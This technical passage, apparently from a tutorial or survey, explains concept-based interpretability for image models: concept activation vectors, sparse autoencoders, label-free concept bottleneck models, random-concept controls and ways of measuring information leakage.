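When two concepts often occur together, their CAVs tend to point in similar directions. Suppose a beard adds 1 to the first coordinate of a backbone's representation and a necktie adds 1 to the second. Half the people in the photographs have beards. Of these, 80% wear a necktie, compared with 20% of the others. The average vector is (1, 0.8) with a beard and (0, 0.2) without, so the difference of means for "beard" is (1, 0.6). By the same calculation, the direction for "necktie" is (0.6, 1). The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.88, although the backbone represents the concepts separately. Adding photographs from the same source would make this result more stable but would not remove the similarity.

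The error also affects TCAV. If a label depends only on neckties, its gradient is (0, 1). The sensitivity along the beard direction is then positive for every image, so the TCAV score for beards is 1.

Nicolson and colleagues produced this error in a trained network. They drew images of coloured shapes in which only triangles could be red, and trained the network to recognise striped triangles of any colour. The network found every striped triangle in the test images, so it probably wasn't relying on red. The TCAV score for red was still high, because the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were similar.

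A linear classifier can avoid the mixture in the beard example by using only the first coordinate, but its vector can also include coordinates that a beard doesn't affect. Suppose instead that the first coordinate records beard plus brightness and the second records only brightness. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so its vector is (1, −1). If brightness is unrelated to beards, the difference of means correctly gives (1, 0), because a beard changes only the first coordinate. The difference of means is therefore better for showing what changes when a beard appears, although the classifier's vector is better for detecting beards.

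Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, push the directions apart after finding them. If the rows of the matrix $C$ are the CAVs, each of length 1, they add the penalty

$$\alpha\,\lVert CC^\top-I\rVert_F^2,$$

which is $\alpha$ times the sum of the squared cosines between different CAVs, counting each pair twice. On photographs of faces and computer-drawn birds, this made the directions almost perpendicular, and they still separated images with and without each concept about as well as before. If $\alpha$ is too large, the likely result is random perpendicular directions.

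Good separation on the same photographs is weak evidence that the method has isolated the concepts. A beard direction that partly detects neckties will do well wherever the two occur together. A stricter test needs photographs of bearded people without neckties and clean-shaven people with them.

### Aligning the axes during training

A developer who is willing to train the network further can use concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced in 2020. It gives each chosen concept its own coordinate axis. A whitening layer first subtracts the mean $\mu$ from the feature vector $a$ and removes the correlations between coordinates, using their covariance matrix $\Sigma$. A rotation $Q$ then turns the axes:

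$$z=Q^\top\Sigma^{-1/2}(a-\mu).$$

After whitening, every coordinate has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. Rotation preserves both properties, so the method can use a rotation that gives images of each concept high values on the axis assigned to that concept. Training alternates between improving the label predictions and adjusting the rotation. The developer needs example images for each concept but doesn't have to label every training image with its concepts.

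Uncorrelated axes can't exactly match correlated concepts. If the labels for "beard" and "necktie" have a correlation of 0.6 and the method treats them equally, each axis can have a correlation of at most 0.95 with its own label. If the correlation between the labels is 0.9, the limit falls to 0.85. Concept whitening also can't prevent a poor set of examples from giving an axis the wrong meaning.

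### Directions from phrases

A vision-language model can score a concept without example images, using the cosine between the vector of a phrase naming the concept and the image's vector. To choose between phrases, CLIP multiplies the cosines by a learned scale of about 100 and applies the softmax function to get a probability for each phrase.

Suppose an X-ray has a cosine of 0.28 with "fractured bone" and 0.24 with "healthy bone". The probability of the first phrase is

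$$\frac{e^{28}}{e^{28}+e^{24}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4}}=0.98.$$

The probability of 0.98 compares only two phrases, and the large scale turns a difference of 0.04 between their cosines into near-certainty. It doesn't mean that 98% of such X-rays show a fracture. If a different wording lowered the first cosine to 0.26, the probability would be 0.88, and at 0.24 it would be 0.50. Adding a third phrase, "an X-ray of a hand", with a cosine of 0.30 would reduce the original 0.98 to 0.12, even though the new phrase is compatible with a fracture. The phrases should therefore be alternatives to each other, such as the presence and absence of one finding.

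The wording of a text prompt affects CLIP's results because CLIP learned from captions, which are rarely single words. Radford and colleagues raised its accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, by 1.3 percentage points by writing "A photo of a" before each class name. Averaging the text vectors from 80 such templates added another 3.5 points. A developer can test several wordings on a few labelled images and distrust any concept whose scores change greatly with the wording.

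Image vectors and text vectors also occupy separate regions of the shared space, with a gap between them. This helps explain why the good matches reported earlier have modest cosines, and it means that a threshold such as 0.5 would reject nearly everything. If all text vectors share a common component, it adds the same amount to every phrase's cosine with a given image. This amount cancels in the softmax over phrases for that image, but it can differ between images, so ranking images by their cosine with a single phrase is less reliable.

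In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) rescale the cosines by subtracting their mean over the training images and dividing by their standard deviation. They then apply a softmax across all the concepts and compute the entropy. Low entropy means that a few phrases stand out for each image, which they treat as a sign that the list suits the dataset, although it doesn't show that those phrases are the right ones.

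An image vector often contains more information than a phrase can extract. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the ViT-B version of CLIP reaches 68.6% accuracy on ImageNet when it chooses between class names, and 80.2% when a linear classifier is trained on its image vectors using labelled images. On photographs of places, the figures are 41.2% and 55.1%. Part of the classifier's advantage may come from learning peculiarities of each dataset, but a developer with labelled images should at least compare the two methods.

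### Directions from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder needs neither examples nor phrases to find its directions. It learns to rewrite each feature vector $a$ as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary:

$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_E^\top(a-b_D)+b_E\big),\qquad \hat a=W_D^\top h+b_D.$$

The encoder computes a list of activations $h$, one for each unit, and the ReLU sets negative ones to zero. Each unit has a direction, stored as a row of $W_D$, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to the activations. Training minimises

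$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_j h_j,$$

so the reconstruction $\hat a$ should be accurate and the total activation small. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the vector (1.2, 1.6) from the first two directions with activations of 1.2 and 1.6, or from the third alone with an activation of 2. Both are exact, but the second has the lower total, so the penalty favours it.

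Sparse activations don't guarantee that each unit represents one concept, because the preference for sparsity can merge concepts. If beards and neckties usually appear together, one unit for the combination may give sparser activations than two separate units.

*ESSI* (2026), a method for searching autoencoder concepts in a vision model, lists three common variants of the autoencoder. Top-K keeps only the $K$ largest activations, JumpReLU sets those below a learned threshold to zero, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.

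The developer has to choose the number of units and the strength of the penalty. De Santis and colleagues, in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, found no settings that worked for all their datasets. The table shows their settings and results.

| | Birds (CUB) | Skin lesions (ISIC2018) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates in the feature vector | 512 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
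| Units in the autoencoder | 512 | 512 | 8,192 |
| Average units active per image | 7.7 | 17.1 | 39.2 |
| Share of the network's accuracy preserved | 98.4% | 96.1% | 96.7% |
| Concepts left after pruning and merging | 278 | 73 | 2,648 |

To measure how much accuracy was preserved, they replaced the feature vectors with their reconstructions and ran the rest of the network. A large drop in accuracy would mean that the dictionary had missed something the network uses. Other warning signs are many active units per image and many units that rarely respond. Some units are dead, meaning they respond to no training image.

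De Santis and colleagues removed dead and rarely active units as long as this hardly affected a measure of the network's average loss. Having fewer units is useful, but this method could remove a unit for a rare disease, because a finding in one image out of 1,000 has little effect on an average. For medical images, a developer should inspect the rarely active units before removing them.

The paper reports results from three training runs, but all three used the same concept labels, so the small variation between them doesn't show whether a second autoencoder would find the same concepts. A developer can check by retraining the autoencoder from a different random initialization and looking for matching directions.

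### Naming the directions

With CLIP features, the autoencoder's directions lie in the same space as the text vectors, so Rao and colleagues name each direction after the word with the highest cosine similarity to it, out of 20,000 common English words. In their user study, people found the directions more consistent and better named than CLIP's individual neurons. Directions with a low cosine similarity to their assigned word were less consistent.

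The vocabulary limits how precise the names can be. Two directions were both named "bridges", but adding longer phrases to the vocabulary separated them into "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge". When the researchers removed the word for bridges, the nearest remaining names were "prague" and "lisbon". A user who saw "prague" as a reason for a prediction might conclude that the model had recognised the city.

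For other backbones, De Santis and colleagues show GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activate a unit and ten that don't, and ask it to name the unit with a short description. Five of the non-activating images closely resemble the activating ones, which encourages a precise name. Highlighting marks the relevant region, but it can mislead GPT-4.1. The model gave some skin-lesion units names about skin tone, probably because the highlighting covered the skin around a mole.

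The researchers treat each name as a hypothesis. They have GPT-4.1 label up to about 1,000 images for each concept, then train a new concept predictor on those labels instead of using the unit itself as the score. Example images help GPT-4.1 interpret the concept. When it had only the concept's name, its agreement with the human labels for bird attributes fell from the 69.5% reported earlier to 65.9%.

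The new predictors had an average AUC of 0.90 for birds and 0.81 for skin lesions. GPT-4.1 also labelled the test images, so these figures show that its labels can be learned, not that they are correct. If GPT-4.1 consistently misapplies a term, reproducing that mistake raises the predictor's AUC.

Finding the best unit for a concept is also different from finding the best name for a unit. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat both concepts and units as sets of images and show that the two searches can pair them differently. Suppose 80 of 100 striped images show zebras, and a unit responds to exactly those 80. A search for a "stripes" unit may select this one because no other unit matches the striped images better, but the best name for it is "zebra". A developer who tests the unit only on zebra pictures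 won't notice that it fails to respond to other striped things.

### Fine attributes and medical findings

CLIP's text vectors are much less reliable for attributes than for everyday objects. Rao and colleagues tested them on scene photographs with human attribute labels, comparing the images CLIP retrieved for an attribute with the images people had labelled with it. The Jaccard index was 22%, meaning that 22% of all the images in the two sets combined were in both. If the sets are equal in size, only about 36% of the retrieved images are correct. Named autoencoder directions did slightly worse, at 18.3%. Debole and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, also found that CLIP missed many bird attributes and that methods without human labels did poorly on skin lesions.

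The classifiers used to find concept activation vectors (CAVs) can be inaccurate even when experts label the examples. Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma and looked for CAVs for 12 clinical signs, using 70 images for each. With random skin images as counterexamples, the classifiers for these signs were only 50–65% accurate. Accuracy was 80–90% for rulers, dark corners and dark borders, which have nothing to do with the disease but could mislead the model.

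Accuracy for clinical signs rose to 60–75% when the counterexamples were images in which an expert had marked the sign as absent. But the CAV for regular blood vessels was now most similar to the one for irregular vessels, probably because both pointed away from the same "absent" images. A relative CAV, with irregular vessels as the counterexamples for regular ones, would test the distinction more directly.

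Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of clinical CAVs could support an interpretation, even though the TCAV scores looked convincing. Irregular signs appeared to favour a diagnosis of melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and the pattern was similar with both kinds of counterexamples. A plausible TCAV score is therefore no substitute for checking how accurate a direction is and how similar it is to the others.

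Features from a network trained on the relevant kind of images may improve accuracy. De Santis and colleagues compared classifiers for seven kinds of skin lesion, adjusted so that about five concepts accounted for nearly all of each decision. One that used Rao and colleagues' method with CLIP's ViT-B features had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 42.5%. Another, with concepts from a network trained on skin lesions, reached 70.1%. The two also differed in how they named and predicted concepts, so the difference in features may account for only part of the gap.

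## Building a bottleneck without concept labels

To turn concept directions into a classifier, a developer adds a second layer that computes labels from the concept scores. If $f(x)$ is the image's feature vector and each row of the matrix $W_c$ is a concept direction, the whole model is

$$s=W_c\,f(x),\qquad z=W_F\,s+b.$$

The vector $s$ holds the concept scores, and $z$ holds one logit per class. Training the label predictor $W_F$ requires images with class labels, which most projects already have, but no concept labels. The best-known methods of this kind differ mainly in where $W_c$ comes from.

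### Fixed concept directions

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from a trained network and leave its weights alone. They find a concept activation vector $c_i$ for each concept, using 50 pairs of example images that usually come from a different dataset. The concept score is the length of the feature vector's projection onto that direction, in units of $c_i$:

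$$s_i=\frac{f(x)\cdot c_i}{\lVert c_i\rVert^2}.$$

Training updates only the label predictor. The loss includes an elastic-net penalty, a mix of the weights' absolute values and their squares, which pushes weak weights to exactly zero so that each class depends on fewer concepts. If the backbone is CLIP, text vectors of concept phrases can replace the example images. Yuksekgonul and colleagues take the phrases from ConceptNet, a public database of facts such as "a cat has whiskers".

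A post-hoc CBM can also have a residual, a second linear function that predicts the label directly from the feature vector. It is trained after the rest of the model is frozen, and it corrects errors in the concept-based predictions. The table gives accuracy for the first three datasets and AUC for the two skin lesion datasets.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | HAM10000 | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
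| Original network | 88.8% | 70.1% | 61.2% | 0.963 | 0.821 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 77.7% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 0.947 | 0.736 |
| Post-hoc CBM with residual | 87.1% | 68.0% | 61.0% | 0.962 | 0.801 |

On HAM10000, a bottleneck with eight clinical concepts performs nearly as well as the original network. On ISIC, the bottleneck scores 0.736, well below the original network's 0.821, though Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe this as a match too. On CIFAR-100, replacing the 170 concepts with 527 phrases from ConceptNet raised accuracy from 52.0% to 60.0%. The gain may come from phrases that suit the task better or from having more of them.

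The residual recovers most of the lost accuracy because it is a side channel around the concepts. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) measures how much a model depends on such a channel by giving it the same content for every image and counting how many predictions stay the same. The residual also makes edits to the model less effective. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained classifiers on misleading photographs, such as tables that always had a dog beside them, then set the weight from "dog" to "table" to zero and rescaled the other weights. Over ten such cases, average accuracy on photographs without the misleading object rose from 65.6% to 75.0%. With a residual, it rose only from 65.7% to 71.3%, probably because the residual still carried information about the misleading object.

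LaBo, which Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Language in a Bottle*, also uses fixed directions but gets its phrases from a language model. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class, and a smaller model splits them into short phrases. From the candidates $S$ for a class, LaBo picks a set $C$ of 50 that makes this sum large:

$$\alpha\sum_{c\in C}D(c)+\beta\sum_{c_1\in S}\max_{c_2\in C}\cos(c_1,c_2).$$

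The value $D(c)$ is high if CLIP associates the phrase $c$ with only a few classes. The other term is high if every candidate phrase is similar to at least one chosen phrase, which keeps the chosen set varied. CLIP's dot products are then used as concept scores without any training. The label predictor is trained, and a softmax keeps all its weights positive. For each class, the starting weights are higher for the phrases that GPT-3 wrote for that class.

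This head start helps most when images are scarce. With one training image per class, LaBo averaged 63.4% accuracy over 11 datasets, compared with 51.7% for a linear probe on the same features. With all the images, the probe did better, averaging 87.4% to LaBo's 85.7%. The choice of phrases also made little difference with all the images, since picking them at random from GPT-3's candidates gave 85.1%.

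Accuracy was also a poor guide to whether a concept's scores matched its name. Yang and colleagues asked people to select which of CLIP's ten highest-ranked images for a concept it actually described. On average, people selected 14.1% of the images for phrases chosen by the researchers' method and 22.5% for phrases from the random draw. The researchers suggest that their method favours specific phrases, which are harder for CLIP to match.

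### Learned concept layers

Text vectors from CLIP work directly only with CLIP's own image features. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) removes this restriction by training $W_c$, so the method works with any backbone. GPT-3 lists the important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. Filters then delete phrases longer than 30 characters, near-duplicates, phrases too similar to a class name, and phrases that CLIP doesn't match well to any training image.

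For each remaining phrase, CLIP scores all the training images. The concept layer learns to produce a similar pattern of scores from the backbone's features. To compare them, the method standardises both patterns, cubes every value and takes their cosine similarity. Cubing gives an image three standard deviations above the mean 27 times the value of an image one standard deviation above, so clear examples count for more in training. The method drops concepts whose similarity stays below 0.45 on validation images. It then freezes the layer and trains a sparse label predictor with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

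On ImageNet, a label-free CBM with 4,505 concepts reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the original network. The concept filters made almost no difference to accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 86.3% with all the filters and 86.6% with none, but without them the three largest weights for "automobile" belonged to the concepts "cars", "car" and "a car". When Oikarinen and colleagues generated a new concept list for ImageNet, accuracy stayed the same, but the concepts behind individual predictions could change considerably.

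*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) replaces CLIP's scores with labels from the object detector Grounding DINO. For every training image, the detector searches for the phrases a language model listed for the image's class and draws a box around each one it finds. If the detector's confidence in a box is high enough, the method labels the phrase as present. It drops phrases the detector never finds, which helps remove non-visual ones such as "loud music". The concept layer learns to predict these labels, partly from images cropped to the boxes, and a sparse label predictor follows.

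The detector looks only for phrases on the list for the image's own class. If "long bill" is on the list for pelicans but not for herons, every heron is labeled "absent", even if its bill is long. The concept layer then learns a "long bill" output that separates pelicans from herons. De Santis and colleagues, in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, identify this as a source of leakage.

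| | Source of the concepts | Concept layer | Label predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM | Example images or ConceptNet phrases | Fixed | Learned, sparse |
| LaBo | GPT-3 phrases | Fixed | Learned, positive weights |
| Label-free CBM | GPT-3 phrases | Learned from CLIP's scores, then frozen | Learned, sparse |
| VLG-CBM | Language-model phrases that a detector finds | Learned from the detector's labels, then frozen | Learned, sparse |

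All four can use a frozen backbone.

### Why almost any concept list can work

Putting the model's two equations together gives

$$z=W_F W_c\,f(x)+b.$$

The product of two matrices is another matrix, so the model computes a linear function of the feature vector, as a linear probe does. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem, because the label predictor may be able to undo the concept layer and recover the probe, whatever the concepts are.

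Suppose the feature vector has two coordinates and the best linear classifier has weights $W=(2,-1)$. Choose an arbitrary concept layer and name its two rows "jurisprudence" and "magistrate". The label predictor $(2,-3)$ restores the classifier exactly:

$$(2,-3)\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=(2,-1).$$

For an image with feature vector $(3,1)$, the original logit is $2\cdot3-1=5$. The concept scores are 4 for "jurisprudence" and 1 for "magistrate", so the bottleneck's logit is also $2\cdot4-3\cdot1=5$. A user would read that "jurisprudence" contributed 8 and "magistrate" contributed −3, and the model would be as accurate as the probe.

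To restore every possible classifier, the concept layer needs as many independent rows as the feature vector has coordinates, and so at least that many concepts. With only the row $(1,1)$, the images $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$ both score 4, so no label predictor can separate them, even though their original logits are 5 and −1. The penalty on the weights must also be weak. If the label predictor above could use only one concept, the combined weights would have the form $(a,a)$ or $(0,a)$, never $(2,-1)$. Nearly identical concepts also make the original classifier harder to restore, because using the difference between them takes large weights of opposite sign, which the penalty discourages.

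An approximation needs fewer concepts. For $k$ random directions and a feature vector with $d$ coordinates, Srivastava and colleagues prove that the expected squared error in reproducing a logit is at most

$$\lambda_{\max}\Big(1-\frac{k}{d}\Big)\lVert w\rVert^2\quad\text{for }k<d,$$

and zero for $k\ge d$. Here $w$ holds the weights of the original classifier and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the features in the direction where they vary most. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that far fewer than $d$ may be enough, because the feature vectors of real images tend to occupy only a small part of the space. If they all lie in a subspace of $m$ dimensions, $m$ random directions normally allow exact recovery.

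Some published models have more concepts than embedding coordinates, and others have fewer. The label-free CBM for ImageNet has 4,505 concepts for 2,048 coordinates, so the main obstacle to full recovery is its sparse label predictor. The label-free CBM for birds has only 211 concepts for 512 coordinates, so the number of concepts restricts it. LaBo uses 50,000 phrases for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but its positive weights rule out many label predictors that an ordinary linear layer could learn.

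Tapli and colleagues conclude that a linear CBM ignores its concept layer, which is a stronger claim than the algebra supports. A label-free CBM freezes its concept layer before training the label predictor, so the concept scores may well fit their names. If they do, the contributions correctly describe how the model reached its answer. But because the model is linear, meaningless concepts could give the same accuracy, so high accuracy isn't evidence that the scores fit their names.

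### Experiments with meaningless concepts

In practice, a CBM can be accurate even when its concepts have nothing to do with the images. Tapli and colleagues built two linear CBMs on ResNet-50 features. One used random letter strings as concepts, and the other used words from Wikipedia's article on Roman law. Both were over 85% accurate on ImageNet100, a 100-class version of ImageNet.

Srivastava and colleagues tested how far sparsity prevents this. They measured sparsity by the number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of nonzero weights per class. The table gives accuracy at an NEC of 5. The "random" model's concept layer has random, untrained weights, and the last column uses a backbone already trained to recognise bird species.

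| | CIFAR-10, CLIP | ImageNet, CLIP | CUB, CLIP | CUB, bird-trained ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.6% | 18.0% | 25.4% | 68.9% |
| Label-free CBM | 84.1% | 52.9% | 31.4% | 53.5% |
| LaBo | 78.7% | 24.3% | 42.0% | – |
| VLG-CBM | 88.6% | 59.7% | 60.4% | 75.8% |

With CLIP features, five random concepts per class perform much worse than five from VLG-CBM. With the bird-trained backbone, however, the random model beats the label-free CBM by 15 points. That backbone's features already separate the species, so even a random direction probably carries a good deal of information about them. VLG-CBM's lead should also be interpreted cautiously on any backbone, because its labels depend on the class, and a single concept that encodes the class can identify it.

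Showing a user only the top five concepts of a model trained without such a limit is not a substitute for training with one, because the omitted concepts can also affect the model's predictions. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each class, 49% of the label-free CBM's predictions and 81% of LaBo's changed.

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested whether concept scores are meaningful by changing the label predictor rather than the concepts. They used computer-drawn objects whose shape, colour and texture determine which of 36 classes they belong to, so the correct rule from concepts to class is known. If the scores measure the concepts they are named after, this rule should classify the objects about as well as the trained label predictor.

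| | Trained label predictor | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM, concept examples from the same kind of image | 100% | 100% |
| Post-hoc CBM, concept examples that look very different | 100% | 21% |
| Label-free CBM, labels from CLIP | 99% | 54% |
| VLG-CBM, labels from Grounding DINO | 100% | 4% |

Guessing would give about 3%. The trained label predictors had adapted to scores that didn't represent the named concepts, so their accuracy didn't reveal the problem. The test puts VLG-CBM at a disadvantage because Grounding DINO does poorly on computer-drawn images. The detector's errors were also systematic, so the concept layer learned them. A model trained on correct labels with 25% random errors added still reached 98% with the correct rule, so the number of wrong labels doesn't fully explain the result.

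### Adding a nonlinear layer

Tapli and colleagues propose to stop the two matrices from merging by giving the concept encoder a hidden layer:

$$\hat c=W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_1 f(x)\big).$$

The encoder learns to predict the scores that SAIL, a vision-language model, gives each phrase, and the label predictor stays linear. With this change, replacing relevant concepts with random strings lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points, and the results varied more between training runs.

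The concept list now matters, but random strings still work surprisingly well. They lower accuracy by 25 points, from 85.47% with relevant concepts to about 60%, while guessing among 100 classes would give 1%. SAIL's scores for random strings are dot products with its image vector, so an encoder that accurately predicts 2,500 of them can preserve much of the information in that vector. Schmalwasser and colleagues add that an invertible nonlinearity, such as tanh, loses no information, so a flexible enough label predictor could undo it. A nonlinear encoder therefore doesn't guarantee that accuracy depends on relevant concepts, especially if the label predictor is also nonlinear.

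The hidden layer also lowers accuracy. Tapli and colleagues recover some of the loss with knowledge distillation, which trains the label predictor to match a linear probe's outputs as well as the correct labels. On ImageNet100, this raised accuracy from 82.27% to 85.47%, compared with 91.30% for the probe. A linear CBM reached 87.96% without distillation. On Places365, a dataset of scenes, distillation raised accuracy only from 33.64% to 35.44%, while the probe reached 47.33%.

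The probe has access to the whole feature vector, including information that no concept covers, and distillation trains the CBM to reproduce the probe's behaviour. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established whether the distilled models carry label information outside the named concepts, so the models' higher accuracy is not evidence that their explanations are better.

The choice of backbone affected accuracy more than the choice of vision-language model. Replacing ResNet-50 with a newer image model, Perception Encoder, added 6 to 8 points, depending on the vision-language model. For a given backbone, the best and worst of the four vision-language models differed by 3 to 5 points. The linear probe also improved with the newer backbone, from 91.30% to 96.56%, so much of the gain comes from better features.

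The same researchers use the entropy test described earlier to reject bad concept lists before training. They apply it to the 100 highest-scoring concepts for each image, so the entropy can be at most $\ln 100=4.61$, and lower values are better.

| | ImageNet100, SAIL | ImageNet100, CLIP | CUB, SAIL | CUB, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant concepts | 3.66 | 4.48 | 4.31 | 4.46 |
| Roman law | 4.50 | 4.48 | 4.49 | 4.42 |
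| Random strings | 4.57 | 4.56 | 4.55 | 4.54 |

With SAIL, the test ranks the lists correctly. With CLIP, it doesn't distinguish relevant concepts from Roman law concepts on ImageNet100, and on CUB it ranks Roman law concepts above the human-chosen bird attributes. Tapli and colleagues advise judging a list separately for each vision-language model, but these results suggest that the test isn't a sound basis for any decision with CLIP. The test is also weak at cleaning up a list. When one-quarter of a list was random strings, 82% of the concepts it removed were real bird attributes.

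### A procedure for testing a new bottleneck

A developer can run the most useful checks with little extra work, since the features are already computed and only small layers need training.

1. Train a linear probe on the frozen features. This shows how much accuracy is available without any concepts.
2. Train a random-concept control. Replace the phrases with the same number of random strings and repeat every later step unchanged, including the concept layer's training and the sparsity penalty. Use several random lists, and also try a concept layer with random weights. If the probe reaches 82%, the real concepts 80% and the control 78%, the concept list accounts for at most two points.
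3. Limit the number of concepts per decision and compare the model with the control again. Srivastava and colleagues use six limits, from 5 to 30 concepts per class. A limit per class can overstate what a user has to read, because a class with 30 nonzero weights may depend on only three of them in a particular image. De Santis and colleagues therefore count the concepts that contribute to each decision.
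4. Have people label the concepts in a small test set, and compare the concept scores with these labels. If a reliable rule connects the concepts to the classes, use it in place of the trained label predictor, as Schmalwasser and colleagues did.

Some newer designs build a limit into the model. *AnyBottle* orders its concepts and trains the label predictor to work with any number of them from the top of the list, so easy images need fewer concepts than hard ones. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) rebuilds each image vector from a small number of concept vectors and classifies the result. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) arranges the concepts in a hierarchy, which reduces how much a model can gain from random ones. It still reached 75% accuracy with random concepts on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, so these designs also need the random-concept control.

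## Checking whether hidden information reaches the prediction

A CBM can be trained with accurate human labels for every concept and still base its predictions on information that none of the concepts describes. Suppose a model sorts X-rays into healthy bones, transverse fractures (which run straight across the bone) and spiral fractures (which wind around it). Its only concept is "break", and radiologists mark a break in both kinds of fracture. The concept encoder gives healthy bones a score of 0.05, transverse fractures 0.95 and spiral fractures 0.70. Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100%. But the label predictor can use the difference between 0.95 and 0.70 to tell the two kinds of fracture apart, even though "break" applies equally to both.

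This is leakage, and it makes corrections unreliable. If a radiologist confirms the break in a spiral fracture and changes its score from 0.70 to 1, the model will probably classify the fracture as transverse, because 1 is closer to 0.95, the score that indicates a transverse fracture.

Joint training can encourage this behaviour because, as Havasi and colleagues point out, slightly distorting the concept scores raises the concept loss a little and can lower the label loss a lot. In the X-ray example, scoring a real break at 0.70 instead of 0.95 raises its concept loss from $-\ln 0.95=0.05$ to $-\ln 0.70=0.36$. If the two fractures are equally common, distorting the score for one of them raises the average concept loss over all fractures by 0.15. The label loss can fall almost to zero from $\ln 2=0.69$, its value when the label predictor has to guess between the fractures. This distortion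 therefore reduces the total loss unless the weight on the concept loss is above about 4.5, and a smaller distortion would reduce it at even higher weights.

### Leakage about the label, leakage between concepts, and side channels

Write $C_i$ for the true value of concept $i$, $\hat C_i$ for the model's score and $Y$ for the label. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$. A score leaks information about the task if

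$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y).$$

In a dataset of 100 healthy bones, 50 transverse fractures and 50 spiral fractures, the uncertainty about the label is 1.5 bits. Knowing whether the bone is broken removes 1 bit, but the model's score for that concept removes all 1.5, so the score leaks half a bit.

Leakage between concepts means that two scores have more information in common than the concepts themselves:

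$$I(\hat C_i;\hat C_j)>I(C_i;C_j).$$

For example, swelling and displaced fragments might be unrelated in the dataset, but the model's swelling score might still rise whenever a fragment is displaced. Part of the contribution listed under "swelling" would then come from the fragment. This can mislead a user even if it doesn't make the model more accurate.

With leakage, a number named after a concept contains extra information. A side channel carries that information in unnamed numbers instead, so the concept scores may still mean what their names suggest. CEMs are a borderline case because each of their concept vectors belongs to a named concept. Debot and Marra still count these vectors as a side channel, since only the probabilities have a meaning that people can check.

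### Experiments that exposed leakage

Leakage can occur without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained the concept encoder first and froze it, so the label could not influence the concept scores. The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always absent and their true values contained no information about the label. A label predictor given only the concept probabilities should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

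The probabilities were informative because they depended on where an image lay relative to the encoder's decision boundary. The activation for "is a 4" correlated strongly (−0.72) with the direction in which the images varied most, and that direction alone was enough to predict whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy. Random, meaningless concepts leaked in the same way, and using more of them increased the leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* reports a similar test from 2022 with deliberately uninformative concepts. Accuracy was high with soft scores and fell to about 50% with hard ones.

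In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used joint training with an incomplete concept set. They drew three independent random numbers for each example, and the label was whether at least two were positive. The model's concepts were the signs of only two of the numbers. When those signs agree, they determine the label, and when they differ, the label depends on the third. The best possible label predictor using only the two signs has an AUC of 0.875, because the signs differ in half of the positive examples and half of the negative ones, so a quarter of positive–negative pairs are ties, which count as half right. The CBM had an AUC of 0.999, and each of its two concept scores could predict the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

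Completing the concept set didn't stop the leakage between concepts. With all three signs as concepts, each score still predicted the other two with an AUC above 0.6, even though the concepts were independent, so the AUC should have been 0.5. Adding an unnamed unit to a model with an incomplete concept set didn't work either, because the unit often failed to represent the missing concept and sometimes contained information about the named ones.

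Mahinpei and colleagues also found leakage after concept whitening, which removes correlations between the concept axes. Uncorrelated quantities can still contain information about each other. For example, if $u$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then $u$ and $u^2$ are uncorrelated, even though $u$ determines $u^2$. The standard test for whitening can also miss information that reaches the label predictor, because the test reduces each concept's activations to a single summary value while the predictor receives the full activations.

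### Measuring leakage in the scores

One way to measure leakage is to turn the definitions above into scores. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, use two measures that Parisini and colleagues proposed in 2025. Let $\Delta_i$ be the number of bits by which score $i$ provides more information about the label than the true concept does. Concept–task leakage (CTL) divides this excess by the uncertainty about the label and counts negative values as zero:

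$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_i)}{H(Y)}.$$

In the fracture example, this is 0.5/1.5 = 0.33. Inter-concept leakage (ICL) applies the same idea to pairs of concepts. It is the number of bits two scores share beyond those the true concepts share, divided by the geometric mean of the two scores' entropies.

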